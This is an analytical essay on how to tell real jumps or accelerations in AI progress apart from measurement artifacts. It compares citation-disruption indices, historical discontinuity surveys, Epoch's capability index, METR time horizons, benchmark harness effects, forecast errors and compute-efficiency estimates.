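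The index can also lower a paper's score when its idea succeeds. The Transformer relies on attention, but the paper introducing it cites both the attention paper and an older paper that the attention paper built on. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) points out that this citation therefore counts as non-disruptive. It adds to j in the formula and lowers the attention paper's score, although the Transformer is the best evidence of how important attention was.

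Yearly averages also hide breakthroughs. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues found that three versions of the index stayed near zero while Transformers replaced recurrent networks as the standard design for processing language. If one paper in 100 scores 0.5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005.

### Team size and reference counts from 1983 to 2023

Some researchers look for signs that each new advance requires more knowledge than the last. In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) examined 5,186 papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-running AI journals and conferences, plus 1,422 arXiv papers with more than 15 citations. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose over time, and faster on arXiv. Harrison took this as good evidence that AI researchers need to know more than they used to before they can contribute.

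A commenter replied that academic culture could explain both trends. For example, graduate students are under pressure to appear on more papers, and they can do so by collaborating more. Harrison agreed that the original wording was too strong and called the results a "weak update" to an existing belief. That seems right, since neither number measures what a researcher had to learn.

The study is even less informative about jumps. It doesn't record the size of any advance, and a breakthrough by a small team would barely change a yearly average. A steady rise in team size is compatible with smooth progress, a few large jumps, or no progress. The 12 publications also leave out NeurIPS, because the data contained too few of its early papers. But the longer reference lists matter for the disruption index, because they could make AI look less disruptive even if its advances were as large as before.

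### Why a new breakthrough has no reliable disruption score

Researchers often calculate a paper's disruption score from its first five years of citations. The Transformer paper appeared in the second quarter of 2017, so they could not calculate its five-year score until the second quarter of 2022. By then, Transformers had replaced most recurrent networks in language research.

A shorter period gives a score sooner, but the score may be wrong. Authors often cite both the new method and the old one at first, to compare them, and stop citing the old one only once the new one is standard. The invented figures below are running totals for one paper.

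| Years after publication | i | j | k | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 160 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 900 | 400 | 500 | 0.28 |

A forecaster would call this paper consolidating after one year and disruptive after five. Even five years can be too short. Lin and colleagues describe a dispute over whether large teams produce more disruptive work than small ones. Large teams appear to when disruption is measured over five years, but the relationship reverses beyond about ten years.

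Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tried to avoid the disruption index's five-year wait by having a language model read the abstracts of 39,116 language-processing papers from 2013 to 2022 and judge whether each paper's method relied on recurrent networks. An alarm went off when the share that did was unusually high for two quarters in a row. The alarm came in the first quarter of 2016, more than six years before the Transformer's disruption score could be calculated. Five of those years are the index's waiting period. The other five quarters are weak evidence of early detection, because the share of papers relying on recurrent networks was at its peak and the alarm may have detected the old method's popularity rather than its coming replacement.

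Novelty scores can be computed the day a paper appears, but they can't show whether anyone will adopt its ideas. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues tested several measures that need no later citations, including the prevalence of new terms and the surprise value of embeddings, and none detected the move to Transformers.

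## Measuring jumps in AI performance

Unlike counts of words, topics or citations, performance records directly show how much a new system improves on the previous best. The argument over AlphaGo Zero, for example, began with how quickly the program got better at Go. The hard part is deciding how much improvement to expect by a given date.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the group did this for past technologies. A researcher chooses a metric, such as the weight of cotton a worker can clean in a day, and collects dated record values. For each new record, the researcher estimates how fast the metric had been improving and what value that trend predicted. The size of the jump in years is then

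jump = (new value − expected value) ÷ past rate

Suppose the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and the metric had been rising by two units a year. The expected value is now 610. If the new record is 800, it exceeds the expected value by 190 units, equal to 95 years of progress at the earlier rate.

If a metric does not change for a century and then makes a century's normal progress in one day, it shows no jump by this method, because the expected value kept rising throughout that century. The method detects results that came earlier than expected, whether the progress was sudden or gradual.

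For exponential growth, the same calculation uses doublings. Suppose a record doubled from 50 to 100 over 14 years, then reached 200 four years later. On an exponential trend, the second doubling should also have taken 14 years, so it came 10 years early. On a linear trend, the next 100 units should have taken 28 years, so they came 24 years early.

AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. It skips any record with fewer than two earlier ones, because there is no trend to compare it with. After one surprising gain, it keeps using the old rate, and it assumes a faster trend only if a second surprising gain follows.

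Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are a real example. AI Impacts calculates that the highest temperature at which any material did this had risen by 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911. In 1987, a new material raised the record by about 58 kelvin within a year. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 141 years, so it came 140 years early.

### What the historical survey found

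*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results of AI Impacts' survey of trends, and gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another. The ten events with robust jumps of more than a century's progress were the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and the 1987 superconductor.

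"Robust" means that a researcher judged the new value to be a clear departure from an established trend. If the earlier records are few or erratic, a new one can be decades ahead of the best-guess trend without being surprising. The survey found 63 events that were at least ten years ahead of trend, of which only 15 were robust. Grace would be surprised if better data changed the list of ten by more than three events, but not if it changed by one or two.

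Several of the large jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, although aircraft had been getting faster for years, because no aircraft could fly the 1,600 miles without stopping. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had had the range, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time an aircraft could make the crossing, it was 351 years ahead. This jump could have been predicted by tracking the speed and range of aircraft, but not from Atlantic crossings alone.

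The survey included two AI trends, and neither had a jump of ten years. Grace describes chess ratings as so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet's win at ImageNet in 2012 was only a few years ahead of trend. But that trend was based on two earlier contests, the minimum that AI Impacts accepts, so the AlexNet result is weak evidence that progress was smooth.

### Objections to the metrics and past rates

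AI Impacts gathered about 90 suggestions of possible jumps by asking on social media, offering a reward and searching for images of graphs with abrupt changes. Because these methods favor cases with jumps, it treats the frequencies of jumps in its survey as a loose upper bound.

Jumps were also more common in trends for individual features of products, such as the size of ships. These trends had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. A forecaster who wants to find a jump in AI is therefore more likely to succeed by measuring a narrow feature instead of overall performance. The same jump can also be counted many times, because metrics are easy to invent. For example, if explosive power per gram has jumped, so has explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to set off the bomb. To deal with this, AI Impacts leaves out such near-copies and counts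 events as well as trends.

Whether the same records show a jump can depend on the past rate of progress assumed. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it compared them with a single straight line. When it divided the records into several periods and fitted a line to each, it found four jumps of 12 to 25 years. Both choices are defensible, since the rate of progress changed sharply several times.

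Measuring in calendar years also makes jumps harder to find in fast-moving technologies. A 20% gain is about 18 years of progress for a metric that has been rising by 1% a year, but about three months for one that has been doubling every year. A technology that improves as quickly as AI would need an enormous gain to be ten years ahead, so forecasters should set a smaller threshold for it.

### A small step on Epoch's index

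An AI benchmark usually stops being useful within a few years, once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that it can compare models that are years apart. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped logistic curve that gives the score to expect from a model at each level of the index. In its standard form, the curve is

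expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ECI − d)))

Here d is the index value at which a model scores 50%, and s is how steeply scores rise around that point. The table shows two invented benchmarks with d = 150, for models that improve by a steady 15 index points a year.

| Month | ECI | Score on a steep benchmark (s = 0.5) | Score on a shallow benchmark (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1% | 27% |
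| 4 | 145 | 8% | 38% |
| 8 | 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 155 | 92% | 62% |
| 16 | 160 | 99% | 73% |

Between months 4 and 12, the steep benchmark appears to record a revolution, although the models improved no faster than before.

In Epoch's September 2026 figures, the best score on the index rose from 165 on 1 September to 167 on 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. At a past rate of 15 points a year, two points are 0.13 years of progress, or about seven weeks. Subtracting the two days that passed barely changes that figure.

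Rounding alone makes this estimate imprecise. Two scores that round to 165 and 167 can be one to three points apart, so the jump could be worth between three and a half and ten weeks of progress. Estimating the scores adds more uncertainty than rounding them. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which spans about seven points, or nearly half a year of progress. Some of that error probably affects neighbouring models in the same way, so the gap between two models may be known more precisely than either score. Epoch also re-estimates old scores as new results come in. OpenAI's o1 has a score of 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one, a difference of about ten days' progress.

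Earlier steps were just as modest. The first three rows below use Epoch AI scores for successive record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The last two columns show how much earlier each model arrived than expected from two different past rates of progress. A minus sign means it was late.

| Step | Gain in points | Days since previous record | Years early at 15 points a year | Years early at 8 points a year |
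|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini to o1 (December 2024) | 6.0 | 96 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 2.0 | 104 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 (April 2025) | 2.4 | 16 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Previous best to GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 2 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The slower rate is probably fairer for o1, because nobody in December 2024 could have known that progress would settle at around 15 points a year. Even at the slower rate, o1 was only about six months early.

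None of these steps comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which almost no step could reach. At 15 points a year, a ten-year jump would be 150 points, while the entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra was about 41. A one-year threshold of 15 points would be a more useful test, but these steps don't reach that either.

GPT-4 itself is the most likely exception. According to Epoch AI, it led the index for about a year, and the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months. If rivals improve at a steady pace, a year in the lead suggests that a model arrived well ahead of the field. But measuring the jump requires the trend before GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is the least reliable part of the index. Epoch AI advises caution with its estimates for models from before 2023 because they are so uncertain.

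A deeper objection to all of these figures is that equal intervals on the index may not represent equal increases in ability. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, argues that the intervals come from modelling assumptions. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. If a point on the index represents more ability at 165 than at 130, steady progress on the index would conceal an acceleration. The index is still better suited to finding jumps than a single benchmark, because no one test can dominate it, but a "year of progress" on it means only a year's usual gain in test scores.

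### Benchmarks without a settled past rate

Many benchmarks have too few results for the years-of-progress method. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, with results taken from the website Papers With Code. Only 51% had results from three or more different dates, the minimum for comparing a new record with two earlier ones.

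For benchmarks with longer histories, they used a program to sort 1,079 record curves into three groups by shape.

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The curves in the last group may have causes other than discontinuities in AI progress. Researchers may have lost interest in a benchmark, leaving its curve flat until someone tried a modern system on it and caused the burst. The program also had to put every curve in one of the three groups, even if it fit none of them well.

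Ott and colleagues measured the size of each step as a share of all progress on the benchmark so far:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (latest record − first record)

Dividing each step by the total progress puts very different benchmarks on one scale, but a step's share shrinks as new records are set. If the records are 50, 60 and 70, the step from 50 to 60 is half of all progress. A later record of 90 reduces it to a quarter. With only two records, the single step is always 100%. The formula can show when large steps cluster, as they did slightly in language processing around 2018 and 2019, but it can't show whether a result came earlier than expected.

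A benchmark's floor and ceiling also make jumps harder to measure. Ott and colleagues point out that guessing scores 50% on a balanced test with two possible answers, and that wrong labels in the test data can make 100% unattainable. Very different models score about the same near the floor, and even a huge improvement can add only a few points near the ceiling.

ARC-AGI-3 has had both problems within six months. It is a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, gives the best verified score at the March 2026 release as 0.50%. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the foundation reports 30.16% for that model, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) it reports 62.7% on its Standard harness, its like-for-like measure. (A harness is the code that runs a model on a benchmark and grades its answers.)

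The March score can't be a jump or the absence of one, since nothing came before it. The July score has one predecessor and no trend. The September score is the first that can be compared with a past rate, and the answer depends on the scale. Taking the first interval as four months and the second as 41 days gives these results:

| Scale | Rate from March to July | Progress from July to September, at that rate | Compared with the 1.3 months that passed |
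|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7.4 points a month | 4.4 months | 3 months early |
| Log-odds | 1.1 a month | 1.2 months | About on time |
| Ratio of scores | 2.8-fold a month | 0.7 months | Over two weeks late |

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between a score and its distance from 100%. They stretch both ends of the scale, which suits a test with a floor and a ceiling, and they turn a logistic curve into a straight line. That is a reason to prefer the middle row, but two earlier points are too few to show that progress on ARC-AGI-3 follows a logistic curve.

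The ceiling also means the benchmark can record a gain of at most 37.3 points above 62.7%, or five months of progress at the March-to-July rate. If a system far better than GPT-6 Astra and one only slightly better both got perfect scores, their results would look the same.

The ARC-AGI-3 and Epoch index results for GPT-6 Astra can both be accurate. If ARC-AGI-3 has a steep curve, like the first invented benchmark, ordinary progress in overall ability could raise scores from almost zero to most of the marks within months. Another possibility is that the models gained an ability that ARC-AGI-3 tests and most other benchmarks don't. To tell these explanations apart, a forecaster could check whether scores on other tests of learning in unfamiliar settings rose at the same time.

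### Telling a jump from an acceleration

The strongest finding on Epoch's index is that progress sped up. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90%. By September 2026, the extra seven points a year had added up to about 17 points, or two years of progress at the old rate. This steady, faster progress put AI much further ahead of the old trend than GPT-6 Astra's seven-week jump did.

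Part of the change may still have been a jump. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and compared how well each curve predicted data held back from the fitting. Testing the curves this way is a good answer to the objection that analysts can pick a trend to suit the result they want. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described those three best. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

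In the historical survey, Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If the pattern is confirmed, a real jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

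METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, provides a second series. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Globaia, a website that tracks such figures, this rose from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026. It therefore doubled about 15 times in around seven years, or about once every six months.

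Progress has been faster recently. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Progress since 2024 was 2.2 times as fast as over the whole series, but only about 1.5 times as fast as since 2023. Epoch's analysis of the METR data puts the acceleration at 40%, starting in October 2024. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from the period chosen for comparison.

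The choice of rate also changes the size of a jump. Suppose a new model has four times the time horizon of the previous best model, which was released 90 days earlier. At the recent rate, two doublings take 178 days, so the new model is about three months early. At the rate for the whole series, two doublings take 392 days, so the same model is ten months early.

METR also says that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, because so few of its current tasks take people that long. If one model's true horizon is 16 hours and the next one's is 64, the chart may show both as "at least 16 hours" and miss two doublings. The figure of roughly 17 hours is already past this limit, so METR's series can't show whether there has been a jump since then. Smaller errors also affect values below the limit. In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model and cut recent values by up to 20%. A 20%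 cut removes about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the recent rate.

### Who produced the large benchmark gains

Benchmark results usually come from papers, so researchers can use publication records to study who makes the gains. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, linked about 2,000 results from Papers With Code, covering 25 benchmarks, to the papers that reported them. They grouped researchers and institutions into communities using connections that went beyond co-authorship.

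Communities that included several institutions, mixed universities with companies and kept working on the same benchmark were more likely to improve the best score. According to Ott and colleagues' summary of the study, these lasting partnerships were mostly between American or Asian universities and large technology companies such as Google or Facebook, and they set most of the records and produced most of the large jumps. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that the results can't be generalised beyond the benchmarks they selected. The data also come from before companies began to announce their main results in blog posts, so the study is best treated as a historical account.

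The link between partnerships and large gains may not be causal. Companies with powerful computers may choose the strongest university groups as partners, and a group that submits results for years has more chances to set a record than one that submits once.

Later studies agree that companies had an advantage but differ on what it was. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* finds that industry teams produced more state-of-the-art models than academic teams. In language research, *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) finds that the two groups set about the same number of records, but that industry's records improved more on the previous best. The largest improvement was 255%, for a multilingual model in 2020. The paper also notes that academics tended to use well-established benchmarks, while some of the big gains came on tests where earlier scores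 were low. Part of industry's advantage may therefore come from the choice of test.

Record scores leave out most of the activity on a benchmark. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that results below the best score are useful, and that researchers should also record technical innovations and the resources each system used. The European Commission's AI Watch, in *AI research* (2021), draws a similar conclusion from the study. It warns that very quick progress can mean that a field has tuned its systems to one benchmark and improved them less on the real problem.

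### Choices that create or hide a jump

Percentage gains look largest on tests where early scores are low. Raising the best score from 4% to 14% is a 250% improvement, while raising it from 80% to 90% is a 12.5% improvement, although both are gains of ten points. Measuring the reduction in errors reverses the ranking, because the second gain halves the errors and the first removes only about a tenth of them.

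Scoring only complete success can also turn gradual progress into a jump, much as gradual gains in aircraft range led to a sudden ability to cross the Atlantic. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its reliability on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% to 35% and then to 90%. Recording partial success as well would show the improvement earlier.

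Results from different test sets don't belong on the same curve, even if the sets are part of the same benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a coding agent that scored 50.2% on ARC-AGI-3's public demonstration set in March 2026, when the best verified score was 0.50%. Verified scores come from a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish in full. The agent could also search and run scripts over logs of the games, so the difference in test sets doesn't explain the whole gap. A chart combining the two scores would show a hundredfold jump in a month without any new model.

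The harness can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on another ARC Prize harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in context. Comparing July's 30.16% with the second score instead of the first raises the apparent gain from 33 points to 70. Harnesses also affect scores on ordinary benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses and says that scores from nominally identical tests can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. A better harness can be a real advance, since users care about what the whole system can do, but its effect should be reported separately from the model's.

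Systems often score higher when they spend more per task, so they can improve at a given cost without setting a new record. Suppose the best system scores 40% when it spends $1 on each task and 60% when it spends $100. A new model that scores 60% at $1 per task sets no record, although it gains 20 points at the same cost. A better-designed system can also score higher for less money. On ARC-AGI-3's demonstration set, one community system scored 12.3% at a listed cost of $5,300, while another scored 43.9% for $1,406. Plotting the best score at several fixed costs would show both kinds of progress.

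Finally, a series dated by public release can miss a jump that happened inside a company. If the trend rises 15 index points a year, a model that is 15 points ahead of trend when it is finished will look exactly on trend if its developer releases it a year later. Unreleased models have already affected one estimate. Globaia reports that METR assessed Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in November 2026 and estimated that progress there had about doubled. METR's figure for the company's benchmark trend was higher than Anthropic's published one, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders can't check those models, and METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

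## Testing a claimed breakthrough with several indicators

An apparent jump on a benchmark may come from an uncertain estimate of past progress or a change in the test harness, so a forecaster should also check other indicators. Useful ones are forecasts made before the result, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, how much research AI does, and how much people spend on AI. These indicators respond at different speeds and can be wrong for different reasons.

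### Error against earlier forecasts

A forecast made beforehand fixes the expected result, so nobody can pick a convenient trend afterwards. Its error can also be stated in years, as the gap between when people expected a result and when it arrived. A jump in progress would cause one large error, visible on the day the developer announces the result.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* between 20 November and 20 December 2025, asking them to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, almost five years earlier than the median forecast.

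That score comes from the benchmark's problems for the third quarter of 2025. The problems change over time, and the institute warns that models may score lower on other sets. A reader commented below the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five and the forecast amounted to about two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The experts were therefore probably too pessimistic, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much. The reader also points out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but three different problems between them. The advance over what AI systems could already do collectively was therefore from three problems to five.

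In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives a score of 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025. He may be using a different set of problems, which is another reason to record the exact test along with the forecast.

Forecast errors also depend on who is forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of even faster progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

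| Forecast | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| 421 respondents, Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| 421 respondents, FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 421 respondents, SWE-bench Verified (programming), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| *AI 2027*, overall pace on measurable predictions | 100% | About 65%, later revised to 75% |

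Progress in 2025 was therefore faster than some people expected and slower than others expected. A researcher can check whether a surprise came from unusual progress or from poor forecasts by comparing the result with a simple extrapolation from the data available at the time. If a score has risen from 10 to 20 to 30 in successive years and forecasters expect 32 next, a score of 40 would surprise them even though it is on trend.

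This comparison matters because experts often do no better than a simple rule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave the actual results of four questions about AI progress an average probability of 9.7%. Domain experts gave them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions settled so far, including some on climate and weapons, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend.

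If progress accelerated, forecasters would keep making errors until they adopted the new rate. Todd's forecasts fit this pattern. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old and new trends, and AI did better than he predicted. By the end of the year he had switched to the faster trend, and his forecasts improved.

Forecasts of all-or-nothing achievements can be very wrong even without a jump in ability. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody has formally validated the proof. Even if the proof is correct, AI may have improved steadily until it could finish a whole proof, as aircraft did until one could cross the Atlantic.

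### Compute needed for a fixed result

Better methods let researchers train a system to the same performance with less computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at recognising images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. A jump in progress would appear as a sudden drop below this trend.

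For language models, researchers disagree widely about the normal rate. The estimates collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year once their error bars are included. These are some of the main figures:

| Source | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7-fold | None |
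| Three estimates quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 3- to 4-fold | None |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200, around an overall guess of 20 |

Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a given result tenfold. That is about two years of progress if the compute needed had been falling 3-fold a year, but less than seven months if it had been falling 60-fold a year.

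The calculation by Ho and colleagues shows where much of the uncertainty comes from. They assume that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods and data. The yearly fall in compute is then e^(Δb ÷ k), where Δb is the yearly gain in b. With their central values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, this is e^1.77, or about 6. But they could estimate k from only three families of four models each. One family implies a 4-fold fall and another a 20-fold one, because a small change in k has a large effect inside an exponent.

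*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that switching between an easy and a difficult accuracy target could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate by about a factor of ten. Easy targets make progress look slower because older methods can reach them with modest extra compute.

Rates of progress calculated over short intervals can be absurd. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that improvement repeated every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. It is much more likely that OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI.

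An apparent drop in training compute can also come from not counting all of it. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's ability with 3% of its training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT.

More compute can raise measured efficiency without any new idea. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. A company that buys more computers may therefore appear to have discovered a better method.

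This indicator is slow because someone has to train another system to the old standard before the saving is visible. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, so outsiders may have to estimate it.

### Research done by AI

If a new model could suddenly do much more research, its developer would probably notice within weeks, but outsiders would have to wait for the company to publish figures or let in an independent evaluator. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

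METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR guesses AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

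The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano give AI less of the credit. In an analysis that Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings overlap less than they seem to, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

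Employees' estimates of their productivity are a poor substitute for measured output. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Even if they were right about their own tasks, overall research could speed up by much less. If AI does half of a project 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

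Evidence from everyday work is also less impressive than benchmark results. Naam reports that AI completed 80% of real tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since a specialist might need only a tenth as long as the generally skilled programmer it uses as a standard. Correcting for that would still leave a three- to fourfold gap.

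AI's share of the work can rise for simpler reasons than better AI. Managers may require staff to use AI, or a company may change what it counts as work "done" by AI. Researchers may also divide projects into smaller pieces that suit the tools.

### Use, revenue and attention

Revenue depends on customers paying, so it is harder to inflate than the wording of an abstract. In the survey of 421 people, the median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025. The actual total was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for only about a fifth of the error.

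A jump in capability should raise revenue over the following months, as customers try the new system and sign contracts. But lower prices, better sales teams or extra computing capacity could also raise revenue without any improvement in the models. The wider economy responds even more slowly. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, so the absence of such effects doesn't rule out a recent jump.

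Measures of attention can move at different times even when they all concern AI. Poleg, in *AI Broke Out Three Different Ways*, compares three series up to July 2026, each set to 100 in 2019:

- the share of US companies' annual reports that contain the phrase "artificial intelligence"
- research articles whose main topic is AI
- questions tagged "machine-learning" on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers

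Mentions in companies' annual reports surged only after the trends in articles and programmers' questions had diverged. A forecaster who used only those reports would therefore date the rise in attention too late.

Some of the divergence may come from the sources themselves. Poleg warns, for example, that people may move to other platforms. If programmers ask a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, better AI will reduce the number of questions about AI posted there. The share of annual reports that mention AI also cannot exceed 100%. If a quarter of them had mentioned AI in 2019, that index could never exceed 400, while a count of articles could keep growing.

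### A procedure for combining the evidence

1. **Write down the claim and its thresholds.** The claim should specify the quantity, the baseline period, the size of the change and the time allowed for each indicator to respond. It also needs a measurable threshold, or people will dispute whether AI has crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July 2026 models were low, but thinks the company may already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.
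2. **Choose indicators whose errors have different causes.** Epoch's index and METR's time horizons are a weak pair, since developers who tune a model to benchmarks could raise both. Revenue and the compute needed for a fixed result have fewer sources of error in common.
3. **Date the change in each indicator.** A researcher should give a range of dates and allow for known delays, such as the months between submitting a paper and presenting it.
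4. **Test the rival explanations.** For each one, the researcher should find something it predicts that the claim doesn't. If a new harness explains a higher score, for instance, an old model should also improve when run on it.
5. **Report disagreement.** An average would hide it. If benchmark scores double and real work barely changes, both results belong in the conclusion.

Simulations by Ho and colleagues show why the second step matters. Their method for detecting accelerations usually found a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38).

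Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that progress has accelerated. One alarm raises it to 40%. A second alarm, from an equally unreliable indicator with unrelated errors, raises it to 63%. If the second indicator's errors are always the same as the first's, the probability stays at 40%.

The table shows the pattern to expect if only one thing has changed. But a jump usually also attracts attention, so a researcher may see two columns combined.

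| Indicator | Jump | Acceleration | More attention | Hype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test | One large step, then the old rate | Lasting faster growth | No change | No change |
| Error against forecasts | One large error | Repeated errors until forecasters adjust | None | Results fall short of claims |
| Compute for a fixed result | Sudden drop, if the cause is a better method | Faster fall, if methods are improving faster | No change | No change |
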